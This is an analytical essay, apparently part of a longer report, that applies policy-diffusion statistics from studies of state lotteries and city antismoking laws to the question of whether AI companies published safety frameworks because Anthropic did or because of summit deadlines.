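Berry and Berry (1990) brought these methods into research on policy diffusion with *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, a study of why US states set up lotteries. New Hampshire was the first in 1964, and 26 other states had followed by 1986. For each of the 48 mainland states, Berry and Berry recorded whether it adopted a lottery in each year from 1964 to 1986 that the state began without one. Their main model used 857 of these state-years, and only about 3% of them were adoptions.

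Before this study, researchers had mostly explained adoption either by a state's own politics and economy or by what neighboring states had done. Berry and Berry thought that neither explanation made sense alone. A state doesn't copy its neighbors regardless of its own circumstances, and officials who read newspapers and meet colleagues from other states almost certainly know what neighboring states are doing.

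Combining the two also matters statistically, because when two causes are correlated, leaving one out distorts the estimated effect of the other. Neighboring states tend to resemble each other. Lutter (2011), in *The Adoption of Lotteries in the United States, 1964–2007*, notes that evangelical Protestants, who often oppose gambling, make up less than 15% of the population in many northeastern states and over half in some southern ones. The Northeast adopted lotteries first. A model that included neighbors but not religion would attribute the closely timed northeastern adoptions entirely to the influence of neighbors, while one with only religion would attribute to religion adoptions that happened because the state next door had a lottery.

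Berry and Berry therefore put both kinds of cause into one equation. They used a probit model, which, like a logit, converts a weighted sum of causes into a probability, but uses the normal distribution to do so. The table gives their estimates and, for each variable, the closest equivalent for a company deciding whether to publish a safety framework. The variables have different units, so the sizes of their coefficients can't be compared.

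| Variable in the lottery study | Coefficient | Closest company equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Election year for governor | 0.82 | Month of a major model release |
| Neither an election year nor the year after | 0.59 | Months leading up to a release |
| Income per person, previous year | 0.023 | Money and staff for safety testing |
| State budget balance, previous year | −1.69 | Lack of need for outsiders' trust |
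| One party controls governor and legislature | −0.40 | One person or group controls the company |
| Share of religious fundamentalists | −0.034 | Opposition in the company to limits on its models |
| Number of neighbors with a lottery | 0.27 | Number of close rivals with a framework |

The coefficient on neighbors is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling error alone. Berry and Berry also predicted that states under one-party control would adopt more readily, but the estimate had the opposite sign. They counted the budget result as support for their hypothesis that states adopt lotteries when short of money, although the estimate was not statistically significant.

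A probit coefficient of 0.27 means little by itself, so Berry and Berry calculated the probabilities that the model implies. For this they dropped party control, which changed the coefficient on neighbors to 0.25. Consider a state in an election year with average finances, income and religion. The weighted sum of its causes is −2.22 if no neighbor has a lottery, and the normal distribution turns this into a probability of 0.013. Six adopting neighbors add 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which brings the sum to −0.72 and the probability to 0.234. The steps in between are uneven:

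| Neighbors with a lottery | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of adopting that year | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.164 | 0.234 |

Yearly hazards can be combined into longer forecasts by multiplying together each year's chance of not adopting. According to the model, a state in poor financial health with two adopting neighbors has a 6.3% chance of adopting a lottery in an election year, 1.0% in the year after and 3.9% in each of the other two years. Its chance of not adopting in any of the four years is 0.937 × 0.990 × 0.961 × 0.961, or about 86%, so even a state under some pressure from its finances and its neighbors would probably still have no lottery by the next election.

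Berry and Berry concluded that neighbors matter more when a state already has a motive to adopt. In the year after an election, six adopting neighbors raise the probability only from 0.001 to 0.065, a much smaller gain than in an election year. But they acknowledged in a note that a probit model always produces some such pattern, because the same change in the weighted sum of predictors moves the probability less when the probability is close to zero. Measured as a ratio, the effect of neighbors is larger in the year after an election. Their conclusion therefore depends a good deal on using a probit model and measuring effects as differences in probability.

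### How far the lottery result can be trusted

If neighboring states had seemed to influence each other only because they were alike, the coefficient on neighbors should have fallen to about zero once the model included the states' own characteristics. It did not, and that is the study's best evidence of diffusion. But the model controls only for characteristics that Berry and Berry measured. Lutter points out that many New England states had inadequate tax systems and went through a deeper slump in the 1970s than states in the West or South. A yearly budget balance may not capture all of that, and the coefficient on neighbors would include the effect of whatever it missed.

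Their equation also has no term for time. The number of neighbors with a lottery can only go up, so if lotteries were becoming more acceptable everywhere, the estimated effect of neighbors would include some of that trend. *Duration Dependence, Functional Form, and Corrected Standard Errors* later used the same data to show how researchers should deal with this and related problems.

Lutter's own analysis covers all fifty states up to 2007, with 44 adoptions in 1,255 state-years, and includes the number of years since the process began. Adoption became more likely as the years passed, but neighbors still had a significant positive effect. The general finding therefore holds despite the most obvious objection, that adoption simply became more likely over time. When Lutter divided the period into three, none of the parts showed a clear positive effect of neighbors by itself, though each contains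 so few adoptions that the estimates are very imprecise.

### From states to companies

Company characteristics are the easier part to translate. The lottery model included income per person because a lottery needs residents who can afford tickets. A company needs people and computing time to run the tests it promises in a safety framework, so its safety budget is a reasonable counterpart, although most companies don't publish it. Control of government by one party corresponds loosely to control of a company by one founder or shareholder, which outsiders can often check.

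A lottery brings in money, so a budget deficit is a motive to adopt one. A safety framework might bring in trust, and the companies that need trust most are perhaps those that sell to governments or cautious businesses. The share of revenue from such customers, where known, would be a fair measure of that need. Religious opposition to lotteries has no good equivalent. Berry and Berry used 1971 figures on church membership, which nobody had collected with lotteries in mind. Opposition to a safety framework would come from executives, researchers or investors, and outsiders mostly know their views from public statements, which may be influenced by what rivals have done.

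Elections are even harder to replace. The law sets their dates years ahead, and those dates differ between states, so in a given year elections change the motive to adopt in some states but not others. The closest equivalent for a company is a model release, but the company chooses the date and may delay the release until its framework is ready, in which case the framework determines the timing of the release. International summits have fixed dates, but every company faces them at the same time.

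The most serious loss in moving from state lotteries to AI companies is that companies have no borders. State borders existed long before lotteries, and they matter because people can drive across one to buy a ticket, taking their money with them. Because each state has different neighbors, some states had three adopting neighbors in the same year that others had none, and the model estimates influence from that contrast. If every AI company counts as every other's neighbor, they all have nearly the same exposure in any month and the contrast disappears. A researcher could instead define closeness by shared customers, shared investors or movement of staff, but would have to defend the definition. It should use ties that existed before September 2023, because companies may later form ties with the rivals whose practices they already meant to follow.

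Factors used to explain adoption need to be measured before the decision to adopt. Berry and Berry used the previous year's budget to explain lottery adoption, so that revenue from a new lottery couldn't affect the budget figure. Similarly, a company's safety team may grow because the company has decided to publish a framework and needs people to write it. Measuring the team one month before publication wouldn't solve this, since the decision probably came earlier.

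### Pairs of actors, and actors that never adopt

A *dyadic* model makes a pair of actors the unit of observation. Mallinson and Jansa describe the usual version, in which the outcome is 1 when the second actor's policy moves toward the first's. The data exclude pairs in which neither actor has adopted, because there is nothing yet to copy. The model can use facts about the relationship, such as whether two companies sell to the same customers, and can show whether companies move toward some predecessors more than others. It also suits documents with several parts, since a company can move toward a rival on capability thresholds but not on conditions for halting development. But one decision appears in the data many times. If METR's order is right, Meta's first framework would count as a possible move toward each of five earlier publishers. The twenty Seoul signatories form 380 ordered pairs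 but account for only twelve first adoptions, so an analysis that treats the pairs as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in its results.

A *cure* model allows for some actors never adopting. The name comes from medicine, where cured patients never relapse. The model estimates both the share of actors that will never adopt and the hazard among the rest. If that share is p, and S(t) is the chance that one of the others has not yet adopted by month t, then the proportion still without a framework is p + (1 − p) × S(t), which levels off at p instead of falling to zero. This seems to fit the eight signatories that had not published by December 2025. But Mallinson and Jansa caution that "cured" actors may adopt later if the politics change. For example, 27 states had a lottery in 1986 and 44 had one by 2013, so most of the states without one in 1986 adopted later. The remaining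 signatories may be just as hard to classify, particularly if new laws require some of them to publish.

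## Testing for a cluster of adoptions after one actor's move

If Anthropic's policy prompted other companies to publish safety frameworks, adoptions should cluster in the months when the policy's influence was strongest. A simple test is to divide the record into periods, calculate the monthly adoption rate in each, and see which periods have the highest rates.

Some of the dates can be made more exact. OpenAI (2023) dated its beta framework December 18, 2023. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework on May 17, 2024, four days before the UK government posted the Seoul commitments. Naver (2024) announced its framework on June 17, 2024. Magic's date is uncertain, but a copy of METR's 2024 report from October 2024 mentions Magic's policy in a footnote. Magic therefore probably published between June and October, and July is a reasonable guess. Nvidia's framework was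 on METR's index by March 14, 2025, so it is simplest to assign it to March.

### Counting the company-months

Leaving out Anthropic, nineteen Seoul signatories could have followed it. Counting whole months from October 2023, and counting each company up to and including the month in which it published, the arithmetic is:

- **Anthropic's policy to the Seoul summit (October 2023 to May 2024, eight months).** Seventeen companies published nothing, which makes 17 × 8 = 136 company-months. OpenAI adds 3 and Google DeepMind adds 8, for a total of 147.
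- **Seoul to the end of January 2025 (eight months).** Fifteen companies published nothing, which makes 15 × 8 = 120. Naver adds 1 and Magic adds 2, for a total of 123.
- **The weeks around the Paris summit (February and March 2025).** Fifteen companies were still in the risk set in February, and six of them published: Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. That left nine in March, when Nvidia published. The total is 15 + 9 = 24.
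- **After Paris (April to December 2025, nine months).** Eight companies remained and none published, which makes 8 × 9 = 72.

| Period | Company-months | Adoptions | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to May 2024 | 147 | 2 | 1.4% |
| June 2024 to January 2025 | 123 | 2 | 1.6% |
| February and March 2025 | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| April to December 2025 | 72 | 0 | 0% |

Adoptions cluster around the Paris summit, about seventeen months after Anthropic published. In the sixteen months before the cluster, the adoption rate was low and almost flat, and it hardly changed even after the Seoul summit. The large rise in the ten months after the Seoul pledge, which looked like a response to that summit, therefore came almost entirely in the last two months.

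None of the doubtful dates changes these rates much. Placing Magic anywhere from June to October 2024 leaves the second rate at 1.6%. If Nvidia published in February, the third rate is 30%. If xAI's draft doesn't count as an adoption, its final version counts instead, in August 2025, which makes the third rate 24% and the last 1.3%.

The zero in the last row could simply reflect a return, after Paris, to the pace of adoption before February 2025. That earlier rate was 4 adoptions in 270 company-months, or about 1.5% a month. At that rate, the chance of no adoptions in another 72 company-months is 0.985^72, or about one in three. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the eight missing companies as having failed to honor their commitment, which is fair either way.

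By contrast, the earlier pace would have produced less than half an adoption in February and March 2025, but there were seven. Something made companies publish at about twenty times the earlier rate. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, dates version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework to February 4, 2025, the day after Meta published its first. Google DeepMind had already adopted a framework, so it couldn't have been following Meta into adoption, and one day is too short to rewrite such a document. The timing suggests that the companies were working toward the same date.

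### The first mover has no "before"

An analyst can compare the hazard before and after Seoul or Paris, but not before and after Anthropic's policy. Mallinson and Jansa write that policy diffusion researchers usually count no state as at risk until one has adopted, so the data begin with the first adoption. This is sensible because it is hard to say when a state became able to adopt a policy that nobody had yet tried, but it leaves no period in the data without the first mover's example.

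Adding earlier months doesn't help by itself. The adoption rate before the first adoption is zero no matter who goes first, so the hazard ratio's denominator is zero.

One remedy is to start the observation period when someone first proposed the practice. The count of adoptions before the first one is still zero, but the length of the wait is now informative. If companies were just as ready to adopt before Anthropic's example as after it, the first adoption should have come fairly soon after the proposal. A long wait followed by several adoptions in quick succession would suggest that the example mattered.

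METR says that it introduced the concept in 2023, without giving a month. If it did so in January, the earliest possible date, and all twenty companies heard about it at once, they spent 20 × 8 = 160 company-months without a framework before September. At the monthly adoption rate of 1.4% that followed Anthropic's policy, the chance that no company would adopt one in that time is about 11%. If METR introduced the concept in May, the wait was 80 company-months, and the chance rises to about a third. Even the longest possible wait is too short to show that anything changed in September.

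The assumption is also too favorable. Companies need time to hear of an idea and write a policy, so an adoption in the first month or two is unlikely whether or not there is a leader. Anthropic, which thanked METR's predecessor for inspiring its approach, may also have heard of the idea well before most of the other nineteen.

A second remedy is to compare safety frameworks with another practice. If the same companies also began to publish system cards faster in late 2023, a general rise in concern about AI would be a likely explanation for both. The comparison can't supply the missing rate from before Anthropic's policy, but it can indicate how quickly companies usually follow a first adopter. OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic did, which looks quick compared with the roughly fifteen months between OpenAI's first system card that reported tests for harm and Anthropic's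 long model card for Claude 2.

The gap for system cards partly reflects release schedules, because Anthropic had no public model to document until 2023. Each practice also has only one first adopter, so a serious comparison would need a few dozen practices with reliable dates. Researchers who study US states have something like this. Mallinson and Jansa, for example, could draw on 83 policies. Nobody has assembled a comparable record for AI companies.

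The third remedy, comparing companies that were more and less exposed to Anthropic, seems the most promising. It compares companies within the same months, so the lack of an earlier period doesn't matter.

Two of the nineteen companies published before Seoul, and both were among Anthropic's closest rivals. If two companies had adopted at random, there would have been 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 equally likely pairs. How surprising the actual pair is depends on how many companies count as highly exposed:

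| Companies counted as highly exposed | Number | Chance that both early adopters come from the group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind only | 2 | 1 in 171, or 0.6% |
| Other White House signatories of July 2023 | 6 | 15 in 171, or 9% |
| Adding the September 2023 signatories that also signed at Seoul | 9 | 36 in 171, or 21% |

The first row can't serve as a test, because its group consists of exactly the companies that adopted. The second row uses a list that predates Anthropic's policy, and it weakly suggests that early adoption was concentrated among Anthropic's peers. But the White House had also approached those six companies first, and several of them were training the largest models. Any of these facts could explain why they moved early. A better measure would separate exposure to Anthropic from exposure to governments, for instance by counting the customers or researchers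 that each company stood to lose to Anthropic.

### A permutation test

To show that adoptions clustered after an event, an analyst needs an estimate of how much they would cluster by chance. A *permutation test* gets this estimate from the data. The analyst rearranges the adoption dates, or moves the event to other dates, and checks how often the result is at least as strong as the real one. If that happens half the time, the real clustering is about what chance would produce.

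The simplest version of the test compares the adoption rate in the three months after a move with the rate in all other runs of three consecutive months. The 27 months from October 2023 through December 2025 contain 25 such runs in total.

| Move | Three months after it | Adoptions per company-month | Runs with a rate at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | October to December 2023 | 1 in 57 (1.8%) | 12 of 25 |
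| Seoul commitments | June to August 2024 | 2 in 48 (4.2%) | 5 of 25 |
| Paris summit | February to April 2025 | 7 in 32 (22%) | 1 of 25 |

Nearly half of all possible windows have an adoption rate at least as high as the window after Anthropic's policy, and every other window with any adoptions has a higher rate. Changing Magic's date within its possible range moves the figure of 12 only to between 11 and 14. The window after Paris has the highest rate, as one would expect.

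This version of the test has two weaknesses. The real window always counts as one of the 25, so the result cannot be lower than 1 in 25, or 4%, however extreme the cluster. The windows also overlap, so the six adoptions of February 2025 raise the rate in three of them. A second version avoids both problems by keeping the calendar fixed and placing the adoptions on it at random.

Eleven companies followed Anthropic. If each was equally likely to publish in any of the 27 months, the chance that six or more would publish in February 2025 is about one in a million. The chance that six or more would publish in the same month, whichever month it was, is 27 times as high, or about 1 in 36,000. The binomial formula is enough for this calculation, but for more complicated patterns a researcher would shuffle the dates several thousand times and count how often the pattern appears.

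So the February cluster was not an accident. The same exercise shows no sign of bunching after Anthropic's policy. Two companies published in the first eight months, and 88% of random scatters would put at least two there. The February cluster raises that percentage slightly, because it adds to the number of adoptions being scattered. Without it, four companies published in the sixteen months from October 2023 to January 2025, two in each half, so there is still no sign of bunching.

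The permutation tests assume that all the months would have been alike without the event being tested. They plainly were not, because governments held summits only in some months, models became more capable, and the companies most willing to publish left the risk set early. A very low probability shows that adoptions were not scattered evenly, which could be because one company influenced the others or because they all had the same deadline. An analyst can relax the assumption by shuffling dates only within stretches that seem comparable, such as the months before Seoul. However, that stretch has only two adoptions, so there are few dates to shuffle.

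A result near 50% is also limited evidence against influence, because the test only detects a burst of adoptions that then subsides. Anthropic's policy stayed on its website after 2023. If it made every other company slightly more likely to publish in every later month, the adoption rate would be higher throughout and no window would stand out. Detecting such an effect requires a comparison with the period before the first move, which isn't available when the actor being tested moved first.

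### How long a response takes

All these calculations need a *window*, the period in which adoptions count as possible responses, and a *lag*, the delay before the window opens. The lag matters because staff need time to draft a safety framework, decide which tests the company can promise to run, and get approval from lawyers and executives. If this takes four months, a company that adopts a framework two months after another actor's move had already started work on it before the move.

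OpenAI left a rare public record from its drafting period. In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described a Preparedness Framework that it was developing. The update is dated October 26, 37 days after Anthropic's policy and 53 days before OpenAI published the framework. If Anthropic's policy caused OpenAI to write a framework, OpenAI must have decided to do so and started work within those 37 days.

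That is possible for a company that moves fast and takes its rival seriously. OpenAI may also have started earlier. The update reports progress on voluntary commitments OpenAI made at the White House in July, and Anthropic wrote its own reply to the British government for the same summit. Even then, Anthropic could have affected how quickly OpenAI finished.

The same problem is more serious for Naver's adoption, which came 27 days after the Seoul commitments. Naver's English text, dated August 7, 2024, calls for tests every three months and another whenever performance grows sixfold, and a large company would have had trouble agreeing on all of this in under four weeks. Naver had also published AI ethics principles in 2021 and set up an ethics consultation process in 2022, so the framework may have been the next step in its own plan. More likely, Naver knew of the Seoul text before it was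 public, since it was one of the original signatories.

Companies can also respond to an event before it happens if they know it is coming. In *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the week the framework was published, a disappointed reader hoped that Google DeepMind had rushed to release something before the Seoul summit and would share stronger material soon. This was a guess, but a reasonable one. If it is right, Google DeepMind's adoption should be attributed to the summit, even though it falls in the period after Anthropic's policy.

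Moving that one adoption makes a large difference. With the boundary at the end of May 2024, the rate rises from 1.4% to 1.6% after Seoul, a ratio of 1.2. With the boundary at the end of April, there is 1 adoption in 129 company-months before and 3 in 141 after, so the rates are 0.8% and 2.1%, a ratio of 2.7. An analyst could honestly report either that Seoul made almost no immediate difference or that it nearly tripled the rate.

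The Paris cluster is also sensitive to when the window opens. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the week before the summit opened on February 10, 2025, so a window that opened with the summit would miss at least those four of the seven adoptions. The window has to open before a scheduled event, but it should open some time after an unannounced move like Anthropic's. How long after is a matter of judgment.

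Here is what an analyst would find by trying successive three-month windows after Anthropic's policy:

| Months after September 2023 | Company-months | Adoptions | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 57 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 54 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 to 9 | 53 | 2 | 3.8% |
| 10 to 12 | 46 | 1 | 2.2% |
| 13 to 15 | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 to 18 | 39 | 7 | 18% |

Someone who wanted to find an effect could choose the third row by arguing that frameworks take half a year to write, or the last row by arguing that large companies take a year and a half. Either argument sounds plausible on its own. Anthropic itself says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks "within a few months", but the gaps were three months and eight months, and eight is a generous reading of "a few".

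The study's end date also affects its conclusions. An analyst working in January 2025 would have seen four adoptions in sixteen months and described slow adoption. Two months later, the same analyst would have seen eleven and described a cluster. Mallinson and Jansa cite a 2018 study which found that medical marijuana laws spread among ideologically similar states. When its authors repeated the analysis with more years of data, that pattern disappeared.

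### Choosing the move after seeing the cluster

People usually notice several companies adopting the same practice at about the same time and then look back for what caused it, rather than starting with one actor's move and checking for adoptions after it. This makes weak clusters seem much stronger than they are.

If eleven adoptions are scattered at random over 27 months, the chance that two or more fall in a month the analyst named in advance is 6%, so a pair in that month would be at least suggestive. But the chance that two or more fall together in at least one of the 27 months is 91%. An analyst who waits for a pair to appear and then finds an event just before it will nearly always have something to report.

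An analyst looking for a move that might have prompted an adoption will usually find one. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 came 90 days after Anthropic's policy. In between, METR's predecessor published its guide to such policies and Britain held its summit. The White House commitments came only two months before Anthropic's policy. OpenAI could have been following any of these moves. If an analyst tests five moves, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Testing each move with three windows and two definitions of adoption makes thirty tests, and the chance could approach 79%. The actual figure would be lower because the tests overlap, but still far above 5%.

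The choice of which practice to study can be biased too. Mallinson and Jansa cite work on agreements between US states, which found that most diffusion studies pick policies that many states adopted. By contrast, a proposed health care compact had attracted only four states when that work appeared. Because frameworks became common, people ask whether Anthropic's inspired the others. Judging Anthropic's general influence would also require counting the safety measures it introduced that nobody else adopted, which attract much less attention.

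This objection does not undermine the Paris cluster, because the event, the approximate window and the list of companies were all on record about nine months before the cluster appeared. The UK government's text of May 2024 committed the signatories to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France. Restricting the test to the sixteen companies that had signed by May 2024 makes the result slightly stronger. Twelve of them had no framework at the start of February 2025, and six published one that month.

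Nothing comparable exists for Anthropic's policy. Anthropic wrote in its reply to the British government that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies, but it gave no date. The forecast that METR's predecessor made a week after Anthropic's announcement comes closer, but it is too vague to score.

Suppose an analyst had made a more definite prediction on September 20, 2023, that at least three of the other six White House signatories of July would publish a framework between three and twelve months after Anthropic. The prediction would have failed, because only Google DeepMind published in that window. OpenAI published one day too early to count, and even without the minimum lag the total would have been only two. The failure wouldn't prove that Anthropic had no influence, but the analyst could not have extended the window to February 2025 to save the prediction, because the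 window was fixed in advance.

Researchers can no longer commit to a test in advance for safety frameworks, because anyone who studies them now already knows when the adoptions came. They can still do so for the next practice. In the week a company announces it, a researcher can publish a short plan that specifies the move, the companies that could follow, what would count as following, and the months in which it would count. The plan should also list the summits and legal deadlines already scheduled. It should state that if most of the adoptions come in the week before one of those deadlines, they won't count as evidence that the first company influenced the others.

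## Learning, emulation and competition

Even a convincing test showing that AI companies follow each other's safety practices would not show why they do. If companies copy what has worked, useful practices spread and useless ones disappear. If they copy prestigious companies, a useless practice can spread just as far as a useful one. If they respond to how rivals' choices affect their own business, one company's caution could make the others more or less cautious. Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top" was about this last mechanism, competition.

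Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, argues that political scientists now broadly agree on three mechanisms of diffusion. In *learning*, an actor adopts a practice because of its results elsewhere. In *emulation*, an actor adopts a practice to resemble a leader or to fit its peers' idea of proper behavior, whatever the practice achieves. In *competition*, an actor adopts a practice or holds back because rivals' choices affect its ability to attract or keep resources, such as taxpayers or customers.

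In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) call emulation "imitation" and distinguish it from learning. A learner focuses on the action and its consequences, whereas an imitator focuses on the actor. For example, someone who avoids a hot stove after seeing another person get burned has learned, while a boy who jumps off the garage roof because his older brother did is imitating.

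A competitor can adopt a practice without believing that it works or admiring the rival that uses it. Competition can also make policies either more lenient or stricter. Governments may cut taxes to keep businesses from moving away, but Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, also describe the "California effect", in which carmakers met California's strict emission standards because they didn't want to lose such a large market.

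### Antismoking laws in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden tried to measure all the mechanisms in one study. They followed the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000, and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. A city contributed one observation a year for each kind of law it did not yet have. This gave about 34,000 observations, of which roughly 500 (about 1.5%) were adoptions.

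Shipan and Volden gave each mechanism its own exposure variable. Most earlier studies had tested only whether a government was more likely to adopt a policy after its neighbors did, a pattern that any of the mechanisms would produce.

The measure of learning was the share of the state's population living in places that already had the law, since a law that affects more people offers more to learn from. The measure of emulation was whether the nearest larger city in the same state had the law. For Oakland, for example, that city is San Francisco.

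The competition measure is the total population of all cities within ten miles that lack the law, divided by the city's own population. If a town sits next to a city five times its size and neither restricts smoking in restaurants, the town scores 5 and the city 0.2. The town's score is higher to reflect that it stands to lose a larger share of its restaurant trade if it acts alone.

They fitted logit models with controls for each city's size, income, education and form of government, for the state's smoking rate and tobacco industry, and for the year. (They also tested the effect of state laws on cities, which is a matter of coercion.) They first entered each mechanism separately, then all of them together, and finally all of them with a two-year lag:

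| Mechanism | Coefficient alone | With the other mechanisms | With a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 3.98 | 3.20 | 2.47 |
| Emulation | about 1.1 | 0.456 | 0.243 |
| Competition | −0.0426 | −0.0320 | −0.0249 |

Every mechanism looks strong when taken alone. A city's odds of adopting the law rose by 49% when the law covered another tenth of the state's population (e^0.398 = 1.49). A city whose nearest larger neighbor had the law was about three times as likely to adopt it (a coefficient of about 1.1). An increase of one standard deviation in the competition variable lowered the odds by a third.

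In the combined model, the emulation coefficient fell by more than half, and having a larger neighbor with the law raised the odds of adoption by 58% instead of tripling them. The drop came mainly from adding the learning variable. San Francisco's law also counts toward the share of Californians who live under such a law, so in a model with only the larger-neighbor variable, the estimated effect of San Francisco's prestige includes some of what Oakland learned from San Francisco and other cities. The learning coefficient fell by only a fifth, and the competition coefficient by a quarter. All three remained statistically significant, but a researcher who tested only emulation would have greatly overestimated its effect.

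### How long each effect lasts

How long each effect lasted was a further check on whether the variables measured what Shipan and Volden said they did. A city that wants to look like a leader should act soon after the leader does, or else move on to copying something newer. The effect of learning should last longer, because results take years to appear and stay relevant once known. Competitive pressure should last as long as the neighbors keep their policies.

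The lagged variables measure conditions two years earlier, so they leave out anything other cities have done since. If emulation is quick, they should capture little of it. The emulation coefficient did fall by nearly half, from 0.456 to 0.243, while the learning and competition coefficients each fell by less than a quarter.

This fits the theory, but the emulation coefficient fell by 0.21 and the standard errors of the two estimates are 0.16 and 0.18, so the fall could be partly chance. A lasting effect also doesn't rule out another kind of emulation. If it becomes normal for cities to have a law, the pressure to conform grows with the number of adopters and doesn't fade after two years. The share of the population covered by a law, which Shipan and Volden treat as a measure of learning, would also reflect that pressure.

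Their results on city size are more persuasive. Having a larger neighbor with the law raised the odds of adoption by 59% for a city of 50,000 people but by only 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. The learning effect grew with city size. Each additional percentage point of the state's population under the law raised the odds by 3.2% in the smaller city and 4.7% in the larger one. Large cities have more staff to study what others have done, and fewer larger cities to imitate. It would be odd for one effect to shrink with size while the other grew if both variables measured only a general resemblance between cities.

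### What the mechanisms predict for AI companies

The same reasoning gives different predictions for safety frameworks:

| | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts next | Companies with the staff to judge others' results | Companies that look up to the first mover, often smaller or newer ones | Companies that share its customers, investors or recruits |
| How fast | Slowly, once there are results | Within months, then rarely, unless the practice becomes a norm | Once business is at stake, or earlier in anticipation |
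| Does evidence that frameworks work matter? | Yes | No | Only if customers, investors or recruits care about it |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first two companies to follow Anthropic, were its close rivals, which fits competition. This fits emulation less well, at least in the form Shipan and Volden tested, where small cities copy large ones. OpenAI was larger and better known than Anthropic, and Google DeepMind belonged to Google. If smaller developers usually copied OpenAI, some of them should have published frameworks in the first months of 2024, but none of the Seoul signatories did. Two adoptions can't show much, though, and governments were also pressing both companies.

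A second prediction based on competition is that a company might wait to adopt a framework until its rivals have them, because a framework could delay its releases while theirs carry on. The counterpart of Shipan and Volden's competition variable would be the combined size of a company's rivals without a framework, divided by the company's own size. For most companies, that ratio was high in 2023 and fell sharply in February 2025, when Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others published frameworks. The companies still without one then had less reason to fear adopting it, although they still faced DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had none. None of the eight remaining signatories published a framework during the rest of 2025, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction, since a gap of that length would not have been surprising at the pace of adoption before February.

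Shipan and Volden also looked for the opposite behavior, in which a city stays lax to attract smokers from neighbors that have passed a law, and found no sign of it. I wouldn't rely on this result to conclude that one AI company's caution is unlikely to make its rivals more reckless, because winning customers from rivals is a much larger part of a company's purpose than of a city's.

### What a company could have learned in three months

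OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic, and was already working on it by day 37. Learning can explain this only if Anthropic's policy had produced some results by then. Gilardi distinguishes three kinds of success that an adopter can learn about: whether a policy achieves its goals, how hard it is to carry out, and how much political support it gets.

There was almost nothing to observe on the first, because no model had yet reached the thresholds for stricter precautions. Nobody had seen whether the tests would detect a dangerous ability in time, or whether Anthropic would really pause.

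Rivals could also learn almost nothing about whether frameworks work from the absence of a catastrophe. A rival might think it equally likely that frameworks do nothing and that they halve the risk of a severe incident, from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of three months without an incident would then be about 99.5% if frameworks do nothing and 99.75% if they work. By Bayes' rule, three months without an incident should raise the rival's confidence that frameworks work from 50% to 50.06%.

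A rival could learn a little more about how hard the policy was to carry out. For example, it could see that Anthropic was still releasing models, but not how much staff time the tests took.

Reception was the easiest result to observe, since a rival could see within weeks how governments, journalists and its own employees responded to Anthropic's announcement. Gilardi and Wasserfallen stress that politicians also learn from this kind of result, and that popular policies can therefore spread even if they do nothing about the problem they are meant to solve. Their example is Switzerland, where proposals for burqa bans spread after 65% of voters in one canton approved a ban, although hardly anyone in that canton wore a burqa except rich tourists.

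If OpenAI learned anything from Anthropic's results in those months, it was probably that publishing a framework was well received. That counts as learning under the usual definition, but it doesn't mean the practice makes AI safer. OpenAI could also have borrowed ideas from the text of Anthropic's policy, but that wouldn't be learning from results, because no one yet knew whether those ideas worked.

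Companies that published frameworks in February 2025 could draw on seventeen months of other companies' experience, but the number of earlier frameworks would be a poor measure of what they learned. Shipan and Volden could use the spread of antismoking laws as a proxy for evidence of success because health researchers had found that the laws worked and cities rarely repealed them. They acknowledge that without such evidence, it would be harder to tell what cities were learning from each other.

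### One variable, several mechanisms

Shipan and Volden also concede that their categories are harder to separate in data than in theory. A nearby city's ban on smoking in restaurants gives other cities a chance to learn, changes where smokers go to eat, and sets an example to copy.

Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, show how widespread the difficulty is. They reviewed 114 articles from 1990 to 2012 and counted which measures researchers had used for which mechanism:

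| Measure | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar position in a network | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Geographic proximity | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Membership in the same organizations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Success of the policy | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of previous adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Two researchers could find the same effect of geographic proximity, and one could interpret it as learning while the other interpreted it as emulation. Policy success is the only indicator that comes close to being specific to one mechanism, learning. Maggetti and Gilardi conclude that a valid measure of learning must include information about whether the policy succeeded elsewhere. Shipan and Volden's learning variable does not meet that standard, because it is essentially the number of previous adopters weighted by population. Their finding that cities respond to widespread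 adoption in their state is solid, but that response may not be learning.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2025), DellaVigna and Kim analyzed 602 state policies, far more than most studies. They found that from the 1950s to the 1990s, the best predictor of adoption was whether nearby states had already adopted. They write that learning, competition and similar preferences could each explain this. They could not observe how effective most of the policies were, so they had no general way to test whether states were copying policies that had worked.

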